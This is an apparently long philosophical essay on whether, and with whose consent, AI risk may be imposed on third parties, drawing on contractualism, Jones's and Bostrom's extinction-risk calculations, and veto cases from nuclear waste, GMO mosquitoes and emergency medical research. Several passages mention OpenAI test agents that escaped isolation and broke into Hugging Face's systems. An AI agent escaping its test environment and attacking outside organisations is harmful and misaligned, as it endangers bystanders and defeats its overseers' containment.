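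Frick argues mainly by imagining a choice made for one child. In Rüger's illustration, a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives the child 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Anyone who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children, so we can tell every child, including those who later die, that we did what was best for them when we had to choose.

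Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because it makes too much depend on whether we can identify the victims. Suppose Vaccine 3 fails in children with a certain gene, and we have tested everyone but lost the records. Each child again has a 0.1% chance of death, so the ex ante approach permits the vaccine. If a technician restores the records, the approach forbids it, although the same children would die in either case.

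In his second, harsher example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one weak box or the other 25. The person in the weak box would die if he shot at it. The other boxes would stop the bullets but shatter, disfiguring the people inside and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would save her. But if the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is in the weak one, each hostage has slightly better prospects when the villain shoots at it, an expected 9.62 against 9.52. An ex ante contractualist would then have to let an unknown hostage die to spare the others a much smaller injury.

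Nearly all future victims of AI are unknown in this way, so the objection matters here. A developer that judged only by prospects would have a reason not to find out whom its tests endanger. Frick limits this problem somewhat. He thinks we may skip a very expensive test that could identify the doomed children, because there are justifiable limits on what we can be expected to spend. That reason does not excuse a developer that could cheaply learn who is at risk.

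The ex post approach has a worse practical problem, because it would forbid ordinary activities such as commercial flight. An airline that runs enough flights will eventually kill someone, and no passenger's complaint about a cancelled holiday compares with a complaint about being killed. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Those remaining principles lead to the same paralysis as rights-based views, even though they don't appeal to rights.

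Frick's approach is therefore more usable, but the vaccine case is unusually favourable to it because the same children face the danger and need the cure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with routine activities that expose people to different risks, so we cannot split the decision into many identical gambles as Frick does. In July, Hugging Face faced a very different gamble from an OpenAI customer, because it stood to gain only a little from better knowledge of dangerous models and faced a real chance of an intrusion. The strongest complaint against better isolation would have come from someone at OpenAI who had to accept extra cost or a delay. Hugging Face's complaint seems stronger even after we discount it for uncertainty, so a contractualist could condemn the test without claiming that OpenAI needed consent.

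### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson asks of any risk who bears it, who benefits and who decides. He accepts that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but he thinks other considerations can override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

In road traffic, for example, a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to the cinema, but she gains from a system with buses, ambulances and deliveries, and she may also drive. Hansson can therefore permit ordinary driving without asking whether each trip benefits each person it endangers. His view is stricter than weighing total benefits against total risks, because large benefits to other people would not justify exposing a pedestrian whom the whole system made worse off.

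By this standard, much of today's AI risk to third parties is hard to justify. A person without access to a model bears some of the risk and may get almost none of the benefit. But Hansson would not require that person's prior consent, so a developer or government could fix this by changing the system, for example by sharing medical advances or compensating people whose computers an agent attacks.

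BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) suggests judging whether terms are fair by what you would agree to if you could turn out to be either the person running a risk or someone who benefits from it. The benefits must outweigh the costs, whoever receives them, and someone should take special care to keep the risk small. Although this agreement is imagined, the test still favors real volunteers. The people exposed should if possible be qualified volunteers or receive extra pay on terms that don't exploit them, with compensation if things go wrong. For frontline workers in the pandemic, this meant extra pay, good protective equipment and early vaccination.

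Hansson's condition is harder to apply when people disagree about what the system is. OpenAI could describe its July test as a small part of AI progress, from which nearly everyone may eventually gain. Hugging Face could describe it as part of a practice in which AI companies test dangerous agents without warning anyone. If developers could choose the description, they could justify almost any risk. The second description seems better, because nobody had to accept that practice to get the benefits of AI.

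### When everyone could die at once

All three ways of justifying a risk work less well when the possible harm is human extinction. Suppose one policy gives each of eight billion people an independent 1% chance of death, and another carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. The first would kill about 80 million people, while the second would probably kill nobody. Each person has the same chance of death under both, so an ex ante contractualist finds the same complaints against both. Many people would think the second policy worse because it could prevent all future generations from existing, but people who are never born cannot complain.

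The ex post approach gives an even stranger result. If the objection to Vaccine 2 is that we know someone will die, it applies fully to the first policy but not to the second, which has a 99% chance of killing nobody. Zameska describes a stricter version, which counts the full harm however improbable it is. Everyone would then have a complaint as strong as one against certain death, even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. This version would forbid extinction risks and any research that someone could link to extinction by a far-fetched chain of events.

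An extinction risk meets Hansson's standard very well in one respect, because nobody can shift it onto others while staying safe. But a system of risk-taking is fair partly because people who lose from one risk gain from others or receive compensation, and neither would be possible after extinction. Any advantage to the person exposed would have to come from her prospects beforehand, so we would need to know whether those prospects are better with or without advanced AI.

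### What Jones calculates

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from additional income. The planner should run the AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

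The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving a 1% annual risk for that long is about 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

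The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, the planner stops when consumption has risen only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should not run the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

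In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when the planner adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk that would still be worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the normal death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, would justify a risk of more than 25%. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on longer lives than on higher incomes, and a company that offers better software is far from offering such an increase in life expectancy.

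Jones's planner also equates a 10% chance of extinction with the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Like an ex ante contractualist, the planner considers only individual prospects. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which could justify lower limits.

Later writers have mostly accepted Jones's framework and questioned what it leaves out. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points out that the framework assumes society can decide collectively about AI, which the paper calls "a big if", and that a total utilitarian makes the decision. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), adds the option of pausing while safety improves. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a coding error in the table of optimal pauses, and in the new results pausing is optimal in some cases. Jones had already noted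 that delay might be best if it could lower the risk. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a newer paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Under the military's order of work, that reduction should also come before acceptance.

### What Bostrom calculates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher figures by considering only the people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is also dangerous for them and for everyone else who is ageing.

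In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

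The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of very long lives. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, for which the same formula gives a limit of 33% if quality of life doesn't improve. He doesn't think people should launch at the highest risk that passes this test, because waiting may make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 20% now and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. His formula then gives an optimal wait of about 3.2 years, when the risk would be about 10%. After that, each further delay would lead to more deaths from ordinary causes than the extra safety would prevent.

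Bostrom's more elaborate models include people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss between a doubled lifespan and immediate death. Including this reluctance makes longer waits worthwhile, but in most of his scenarios the wait is still short. He suggests moving quickly towards the necessary capability and then being prepared to pause before full deployment. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

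In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances "abhorrent". Bostrom estimates that older people generally have more to gain from an early launch than younger people, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom may simply disagree about the risk, but the example shows that a person's age is a poor guide to what they would accept.

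In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objects that counting years of healthy life leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. A respondent concedes that people have such preferences and defends the calculation as one part of a more plausible ethical view. This defence of the research is reasonable, but it weakens the calculation as evidence of what people would agree to.

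A more serious difficulty comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would still raise the average life expectancy of everyone alive before it from 40 years to 56, because the surviving 4% would live 1,400 years each. If nobody knew who would survive, each person's own life expectancy would rise by the same amount, and someone who judged only by life expectancy would have to approve. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a launch would be right. But the example suggests that better prospects for each individual are not enough to justify a risk.

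### Why a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement

If these calculations were correct, they would show that informed people had good reason to accept some risk from AI, but not that anyone had accepted it. Bostrom's heart patient can hear the odds and decide whether to have the operation. A surgeon who calculated that surgery would add ten years to the patient's life, and then operated without asking, could not use the calculation as a defense. Similarly, a developer that launches superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including healthy people who would rather wait.

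Doctors sometimes rely on what a patient would have wanted because they cannot ask, for example when someone arrives at a hospital unconscious. They would normally respect a known refusal. AI developers cannot ask everyone on earth, but they can ask many of the people and organisations they expose. If someone refuses, claiming that she would have agreed amounts to claiming that she is mistaken, and even if she is, the developer still doesn't have her permission.

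The imagined answer also depends on who is imagined giving it. Jones finds that poor people would rationally gamble more for higher living standards than rich people would, and Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) examines the claim that when we choose for others we should adopt their attitude to risk, or a cautious one if we don't know theirs. Even people who agree on this rule could reach very different decisions. It seems to support restraint with AI, but some have used it to argue that preventing human extinction is less desirable than it seems, because humanity's continued survival is risky too.

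Scanlon's supporters can accept all this, because they ask whether an action is justifiable, and a fair principle may not require anyone's actual agreement. But someone has to apply that test, and a developer that applies it to its own project judges its own case. MIL-STD-882E prevents this for Serious and High risks by requiring the user representative's concurrence, even if an official is convinced that any sensible pilot would accept the risk.

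### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to it

Some defenders of rapid AI development think no hypothetical agreement is needed because people have already agreed by using the technology. Hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use AI systems. OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment, the release of successively more capable models, because gradual change gives society time to adapt and respond. Supporters of permissionless innovation want developers free to introduce new technology unless someone can show that it would do serious harm.

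Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) write in *The Social Contract for AI* that "a social contract arises when there is sufficient consensus within society to adopt" a technology, and that the contract may change over time. In their view, the technology also needs a purpose that society accepts, a safe and responsible method, a beneficial outcome and a level of risk that society is aware of. They warn that reckless adoption could cause a backlash lasting decades.

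Adoption has a clear advantage over hypothetical agreement because the choices are real. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows more about its faults than someone who answers a survey about AI. Continued use is good evidence that the benefits to that person outweigh the faults, but poor evidence that they outweigh the risk of a catastrophe the person has never considered. Many people also use AI because their employer or competitors do, and cancelling a subscription would not protect them from an escaped agent.

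Users also cannot consent on behalf of non-users. Customers who buy a factory's paint don't consent to its pollution on behalf of the people who live downstream. Even if a billion people chose to use AI, about seven billion others would not have made that choice. And nobody outside OpenAI could have chosen to use the research model behind most of the July breach.

Gradual release is easier to defend as a way of finding and correcting mistakes. If an early model causes limited and visible harm, developers can fix it and governments can act before a more dangerous one appears, which also benefits non-users. But gradual release doesn't prevent harm from tests before release, and it fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible. It also depends on somebody being able to stop the next release. It gives society a chance to respond, but a non-user who sees the danger growing still can't refuse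 the risk if the developer is free to ignore her complaints.

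## Who can speak for the exposed, and whether their refusal binds

Of the three views, only the one requiring prior agreement depends on a separate body that can speak for the exposed and stop the exposure by refusing. That view is hard to defend if nobody can say whom the body should represent, or if its refusals have no effect.

### Everyone who might be affected

Philosophers often start from the all-affected principle when they ask who should take part in a decision. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes the principle's appeal to its simplicity: if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.

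The principle is meant to solve the problem that *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) starts from. A democracy can't choose its first electorate by voting, because it needs an electorate before it can vote. Goodin notes that even including only the people whom a country's laws bind would bring in foreigners, because those laws can bind people abroad who have no part in making them.

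Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether this should mean people whose interests the decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. "Actually" makes the principle circular, because who may vote then depends on the result of the vote. Suppose OpenAI had put its July 2026 test to a vote among those it would affect. If the voters had cancelled the test, the agents would never have attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have had no right to vote. Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect.

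But almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so Goodin's version would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. It therefore can't be used to set the boundary of an electorate, which was the reason for adopting the principle. The result is less absurd for an AI catastrophe that could kill everyone, since everyone is exposed to it. Even then, no existing body can give or refuse agreement for eight billion people.

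Giving a say only to people who would probably be affected would be more manageable, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities and choose a cut-off. If the developer did this, it would be choosing its own voters, much as a military program's own risk estimate determines whether a user representative has to concur. Equal votes would also be hard to defend. If people deserve a say because they have something at stake, a company whose servers an AI agent could reach seems to deserve more of a say than someone who might briefly lose access to a website.

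In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren answers the complaint that the all-affected principle is unworkable by treating it as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion, rather than a theory of how to organise politics. He bases that entitlement on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. This reply is fair, because the principle can show that a farmer in Kenya has as strong a claim as a Californian who faces the same risk, even though no office exists that could act on her claim. But a developer that plans to run a test next week still needs to know whose refusal would count.

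Future people are harder still to include, because they can't vote, object or dismiss anyone who claims to represent them. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö thinks this is no problem for the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. The usual argument for this claim is that our choices change who is born, so someone who suffers from a choice would not have existed if we had chosen differently. On this argument, a person living beside a leaking waste dump can't complain that their ancestors made them worse off by building it.

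Most people would probably say that someone who falls ill from the leak has a complaint, whatever else would have been different. Even if Tännsjö is right, future people lose only their claim to take part. We could still have strong reasons not to poison them or prevent them from existing.

### Nevada's veto

Nuclear waste is a useful test of whether exposed communities can refuse a risk, because a repository has to be somewhere and the people who live there are easy to identify. Under a 1982 American law, a governor could veto the president's choice of their state for a repository. But Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house, as PBS (2002) explained when Nevada tried to block its selection.

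President Bush endorsed Yucca Mountain in Nevada in February 2002 as a place to bury 77,000 tons of highly radioactive waste. His energy secretary said that 12 years of study, which cost $6.8 billion, had shown the site was suitable. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, submitted his notice of disapproval on 8 April and called the project "scientifically flawed".

The House of Representatives voted to override Guinn's veto by 306 to 117 on 8 May. In the Senate, the project's supporters won the decisive roll call, on a procedural question, by 60 to 39, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site*. The Senate then approved the site by voice vote on 9 July. The president signed the resolution, US Congress's *Public Law 107-200* (2002), on 23 July, fifteen weeks after the veto.

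Before the vote, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local control, pointed out that Nevada was likely to lose because it had no nuclear reactors, while the 31 states with reactors held 62 of the 100 Senate seats. Most of the senators reviewing Nevada's refusal therefore represented states that wanted to get rid of their nuclear waste.

Congress had a reasonable case too. The waste already existed, and people living near the reactors where it was piling up were also exposed to it. If every state had an absolute veto, all fifty might refuse, and the waste would stay where it was without anyone deciding that this was safest. This argument supports letting someone overrule a local refusal, but it doesn't show that the states with the waste should be the ones to do it.

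No repository has opened at Yucca Mountain, because the federal government abandoned the project under President Obama. Nevada eventually got what it wanted, but through years of political opposition rather than its veto.

### Eurajoki and Östhammar

Finland gave the host municipality much more power, because the process could not continue without its consent. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear power producers, investigated four sites in detail and found them all suitable in terms of geology and long-term safety. It could therefore consider local acceptance and cost, and it chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors.

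Eurajoki's council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. The national government issued its *Decision in principle* that December, and parliament ratified it on 18 May 2001 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Stepwise decision making*, 2020). Parliament voted 159 to 3, with one abstention and 37 members absent (Nuclear Engineering International, *Finland approves world's first waste site*).

In Sweden, the Environmental Code requires the government to consult the municipalities concerned, and according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*, they can veto the application. The government can override a refusal only in exceptional cases of national importance. Two municipalities had this power because the plan had two parts. Oskarshamn would get a plant that seals the spent fuel in canisters, and its council agreed in June 2018. Östhammar would get the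 repository, at Forsmark.

Östhammar's council approved plans for a spent nuclear fuel repository on 13 October 2020, with 38 members in favour, 7 against and 3 abstaining, according to NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans, paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020). The municipality described this as a decision not to use its veto. The national government approved the repository in January 2022, according to the Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022), but a court still had to set conditions and the radiation safety regulator had to review the work step by step.

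Some of Östhammar's councillors had wanted to wait and asked why the council was in such a hurry, according to *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020) from MKG, a group that reviews nuclear waste plans for Swedish environmental organisations. The government had not yet asked the municipality whether it accepted the repository, and reviewers had not finished assessing LOT, a long-running test of the materials that would surround the fuel. A community that agrees early gives up its strongest means of getting such questions answered.

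Neither council refused, so nobody knows how the two governments would have responded to a refusal. The vetoes probably had most of their effect before the votes, because a company that knows a town can stop a project worth billions has a strong reason to look for a town that wants the project and to answer that town's questions.

### The Florida Keys

In November 2016, two votes in the Florida Keys on nearly the same question had different results. The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. The males' offspring would die, reducing the number of mosquitoes that could carry Zika and other diseases. ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016) reports that the Key Haven ballot asked residents whether they favoured "an effectiveness trial in Key Haven".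 Voters across Monroe County were asked a similar question.

Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* reports that Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224 (65% to 35%), while the county voted for it by 23,218 to 16,912 (58% to 42%). The county's majority of 6,306 was almost ten times the number of people who voted in Key Haven, so Key Haven could not have changed the county's result even if everyone who voted there had opposed the trial.

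Neither vote was binding. The five elected commissioners of the local mosquito control district made the decision, and they approved the contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, as Gov1 reported in *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. Residents had some power over the commissioners. Three of the five seats were up for election the same day, and WLRN (2016), a Florida public radio station, reported that one commissioner lost his seat after 20 years. But the rest of the county outnumbered Key Haven in those elections too.

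Releases finally began in 2021 on other islands in the Keys. Key Haven's refusal had no legal force, but it may have helped keep the trial out of Key Haven.

### Emergency research without consent

American rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, normally require informed consent from each patient or the patient's legal representative. Section 50.24, added in 1996, makes an exception for some trials in emergencies. A patient in cardiac arrest, for example, can't consent, and treatment may have to begin before anyone can find a relative.

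The exception applies only when the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part offers the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. They must publicly disclose their plans before the trial and its results afterwards.

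When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the rule, people asked whether a community could veto a trial. The FDA answered in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent 61 FR 51498 (continued)* that the institutional review board, the committee that oversees research ethics at a hospital or university, must listen to the community and then decide for itself. Based on what it hears, the board can change the trial, reject it, or try to exclude certain groups. But if few people come to a well-advertised meeting, the board may conclude that the community doesn't object. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children*, a paper on a trial that faced the same problem, states that consultation is neither consent by the community nor a substitute for it.

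The FDA left one kind of veto in place, the authority that some tribal governments already had to disapprove research on their land. According to the agency, American Indian and Alaska Native communities required researchers to present their plans and report their results, and drug companies had recently run trials of several vaccines on reservations under those rules. Communities can therefore have a binding right to refuse without stopping research, at least when researchers have something to offer them.

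Elsewhere, the people consulted have often differed from the people at risk. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected surveys of 42,448 people from 27 trials:

| | Share of people surveyed | Share of patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, at US sites | 16.7% | 29.3% |
| Men | 42.9% | 65.6% |

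The gap matters because surveyed groups with more African Americans or more men tended to be less willing to approve. On the question of holding a trial in the community, each increase of ten percentage points in a group's African American share went with 13% lower odds of approval. Feldman and colleagues had only group-level results, so they couldn't confirm that African American respondents were the ones who disapproved. Still, the surveys may well have overstated support among the people most likely to end up in the trials.

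Support also depended on the question asked. While 86.5% of respondents approved of a trial in their community, only 58.4% approved of research without consent in principle. Since the FDA had not specified how much approval was enough, researchers could choose the question, and there was no standard for judging the result too low.

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful consultation for a trial comparing two common sedatives in patients who urgently need a breathing tube. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. Another 156 people came to town halls, and 82 took part in small discussion groups. About 92% of those surveyed either agreed with running the trial without consent or didn't mind. The consultation and publicity cost roughly $113,000, or about $48 for each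 of the 2,365 patients enrolled, excluding the coordinating centre's own work.

Lewis and colleagues used the feedback to revise patient documents, their description of the trial, and the training of staff who dealt with families, but they didn't track how many changes came from the community. Feldman and colleagues had already urged the FDA to require such records. Without these records, it is hard to tell whether consultation changes the risk itself or only how researchers explain it. In separate interviews, 11 experienced review board members could not recall any consultation that had led their board to modify or reject a trial. The group is small, and researchers may fix problems before a board sees them, but the interviews don't suggest that communities have much power.

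Individuals have slightly more power to refuse. In the sedative trial, anyone who objected could ask for a medical bracelet that would keep them out. Their refusal was binding, but it didn't stop the trial for anyone else. People can use this option only if they know about it. In an earlier trial, 158 people joined an opt-out list, but only 12 of the 304 patients enrolled without consent had heard of the study through the consultation or publicity.

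### Which community decides

In two of the four local cases, a smaller and a larger community gave opposite answers:

| Case | Smaller community | Larger community | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | Nevada: no | United States: yes | Congress approved the site |
| Florida Keys | Key Haven: no | Monroe County: yes | The mosquito control board approved a contract |
| Finland | Eurajoki: yes | Finland: yes | Approval |
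| Sweden | Östhammar: yes | Sweden: yes | Approval |

Whoever decides which community's vote counts can therefore decide the result. A developer will tend to prefer a larger community, which usually contains more people who would gain from the project without living beside it, while opponents will tend to prefer the smallest community that contains the site. If only Key Haven's vote had counted, 419 voters could have denied a whole county a possible protection against disease. The county-wide vote let people who would not live with the trial outvote those who would.

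Even the smallest unit can leave out people who are exposed. Eurajoki could refuse the repository, but neighbouring municipalities could not, even though groundwater can cross municipal boundaries. *Community Divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen 2010) included these neighbours in its survey of local opinion. Within Eurajoki, a postal survey in June 2008 suggested that men and more prosperous residents were more accepting of the repository, while women and less advantaged residents were more likely to want it kept away. The council's vote of 20 to 7 in favour counted as consent for the whole municipality despite such differences.

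An AI developer could similarly choose whether to seek consent from its customers, its home country or the organisations its agents might attack. Customers would be the most likely to agree because they share the benefits. The law, rather than the developer, should therefore decide which group to ask, and should do so before anyone knows how each group would answer.

### Why some communities agreed

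The two towns that agreed to host a repository had lived with nuclear power for decades. In a conference presentation, Jalonen (2014) says Eurajoki agreed because residents were used to the plants and benefited from them, the plants had run well and earned trust, and the repository would bring jobs. In Östhammar, 82% of respondents to the municipality's annual poll favoured the repository in the year of the vote, according to the UK government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

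Nevada had no nuclear plants, so it had neither the jobs nor the experience. This fits the idea that people accept a risk more readily when they share the benefits and trust whoever runs it. But the companies also looked for communities that would agree. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) describes how the Swedish waste company wrote to every municipality in the early 1990s to ask for volunteers, studied sites in the north, and then turned to communities that already had nuclear facilities. Because a long search had singled out Östhammar as promising, its agreement is weak evidence of what an average Swedish town would have said.

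Benefits can also make it harder to refuse, and a yes given out of fear for jobs looks the same as a yes given out of enthusiasm. It is hard to tell how far this applied in Eurajoki. A working party held 21 meetings in the two years before the council's vote, and researchers could read its minutes only after a court decision in 2006. If residents couldn't see what the company and the municipality had discussed, they had less reason to regard the agreement as theirs.

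An AI developer can't easily search for willing bystanders because it doesn't know whom its agents might attack. It could offer everyone benefits, such as cheap access to its models, but most of those people would not have seen the years of safe operation that led Eurajoki to trust its power plants. Hugging Face's direct experience of OpenAI's agents, for example, was a break-in.

### Where the risk goes after a refusal

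Refusing a nuclear waste repository can shift the danger onto other people, which is a good argument against letting the first community's answer settle everything. Finnish law required disposal within the country, so if Eurajoki had said no, Posiva would presumably have turned to one of its three other sites. If Nevada's veto had stood in 2002, the waste would have stayed beside reactors in 31 states. The argument is weaker where the next community can also refuse, as it could in Finland.

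Refusing a repository is worthwhile because it spares the community that repository's risks. Refusing AI may not protect people in the same way. A town can turn away a data centre, but a model trained in another country could still help someone attack the town's hospital. If one country bans a dangerous kind of AI and a rival developer builds it elsewhere, the people who refused are still exposed. Their position is then much like that of the Air Force's user representative, who can withhold a signature while the aircraft go on flying, and they may also have lost their influence over the developer that asked them.

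Anthropic cites the problem of rivals as a reason not to pause alone. This problem is most serious for risks from the general advance of AI, where several companies are working towards the same capabilities. A binding refusal of such a risk would have to cover every serious developer, and only an agreement between governments could achieve that. Employees in some countries can already object to workplace AI through a works council, but bystanders have no such body even at national level.

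A rival's behaviour matters much less when the danger comes from one company's test. If a refusal from someone outside OpenAI had stopped the evaluations from resuming on 7 July, OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI could have resumed the test once it had better isolation, so the refusal would have delayed the test without shifting the risk to anyone else.

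## Whether the public can judge AI risk well enough to agree to it

If OpenAI had asked Hugging Face for permission before resuming its tests on 7 July 2026, Hugging Face's engineers could have read about the agents' escape in May, asked how the rebuilt isolation worked and given a sensible answer. Most people exposed to AI risk wouldn't know what to ask. This matters less for the view that a public authority should decide, because people can live safely under a rocket's flight path without understanding how the FAA calculates where debris would fall. It is a serious problem for the view that the people exposed must agree first, because a yes from someone who doesn't understand the question may not count as agreement.

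### What people would need to know

In medicine, consent is valid only if the patient can make the decision, receives the relevant information, understands it, acts voluntarily and can communicate the decision. These standard criteria are given in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, a study of public attitudes to using AI when seeking consent for surgery. Adults who can decide about surgery and communicate their decision can presumably do the same for AI risk, but the other three criteria are harder to meet. Someone who can't avoid a risk hasn't chosen it voluntarily, and it is doubtful whether most people have the relevant information or could understand it.

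Developers hold most of that information, and some don't publish even basic facts such as how much risk they are willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance because its framework never explicitly states one. The framework describes capabilities that would cause concern, such as enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and use a biological or chemical weapon, but a reader can't tell from it whether the company would accept a one-in-ten chance of such an attack or only one in a thousand.

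Other companies report marginal risk, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they measure it against different baselines. A low marginal risk could therefore mean that a model is safe, or that it and its competitors are all dangerous. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, developers can use the terms of established safety engineering to make claims that nobody can verify.

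A law could make developers disclose what they know, but nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. The 2030 estimates described earlier range from 0.01% to more than 10%, though different definitions probably explain part of the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. On one question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

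Some researchers think such questions are not worth answering. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in the survey because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, he told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). When researchers described their biggest worry about AI in their own words, only 3% chose the threat that out-of-control AI poses to human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because people can worry most about something more likely. But a member of the public would get a very different impression depending on which question they asked the experts.

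People may also judge this kind of risk badly even when they have good information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists several psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and have nothing in their experience to compare with extinction.

### Consent without full information

People nevertheless agree to things they can't foresee, and their agreement often seems valid. Some AI systems can change how they work after a user accepts the terms and conditions, so the user can't know what they are agreeing to. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this "radical ignorance" and concludes that informed consent to such systems is impossible. But people can be just as ignorant in cases outside AI where their consent seems valid. The paper explains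 this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, provided that institutions protect the person's autonomy.

In the first trial of a new drug, for example, nobody can tell the volunteers what the side effects will be, because the purpose of the trial is to find out. Yet their consent seems valid, in large part because an ethics board has reviewed the plan, the doctors must stop if the trial goes badly, and the volunteers can leave at any time.

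Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, discuss Daniel Villiger's claim that patients can validly consent to treatments that change them so deeply that they can't anticipate the consequences. *Online consent* argues against the common view that people who click "I agree" without knowing the terms give defective consent. Taylor, however, argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without impairing their autonomy. If he is right, an institution that protects people's autonomy may not make their consent valid.

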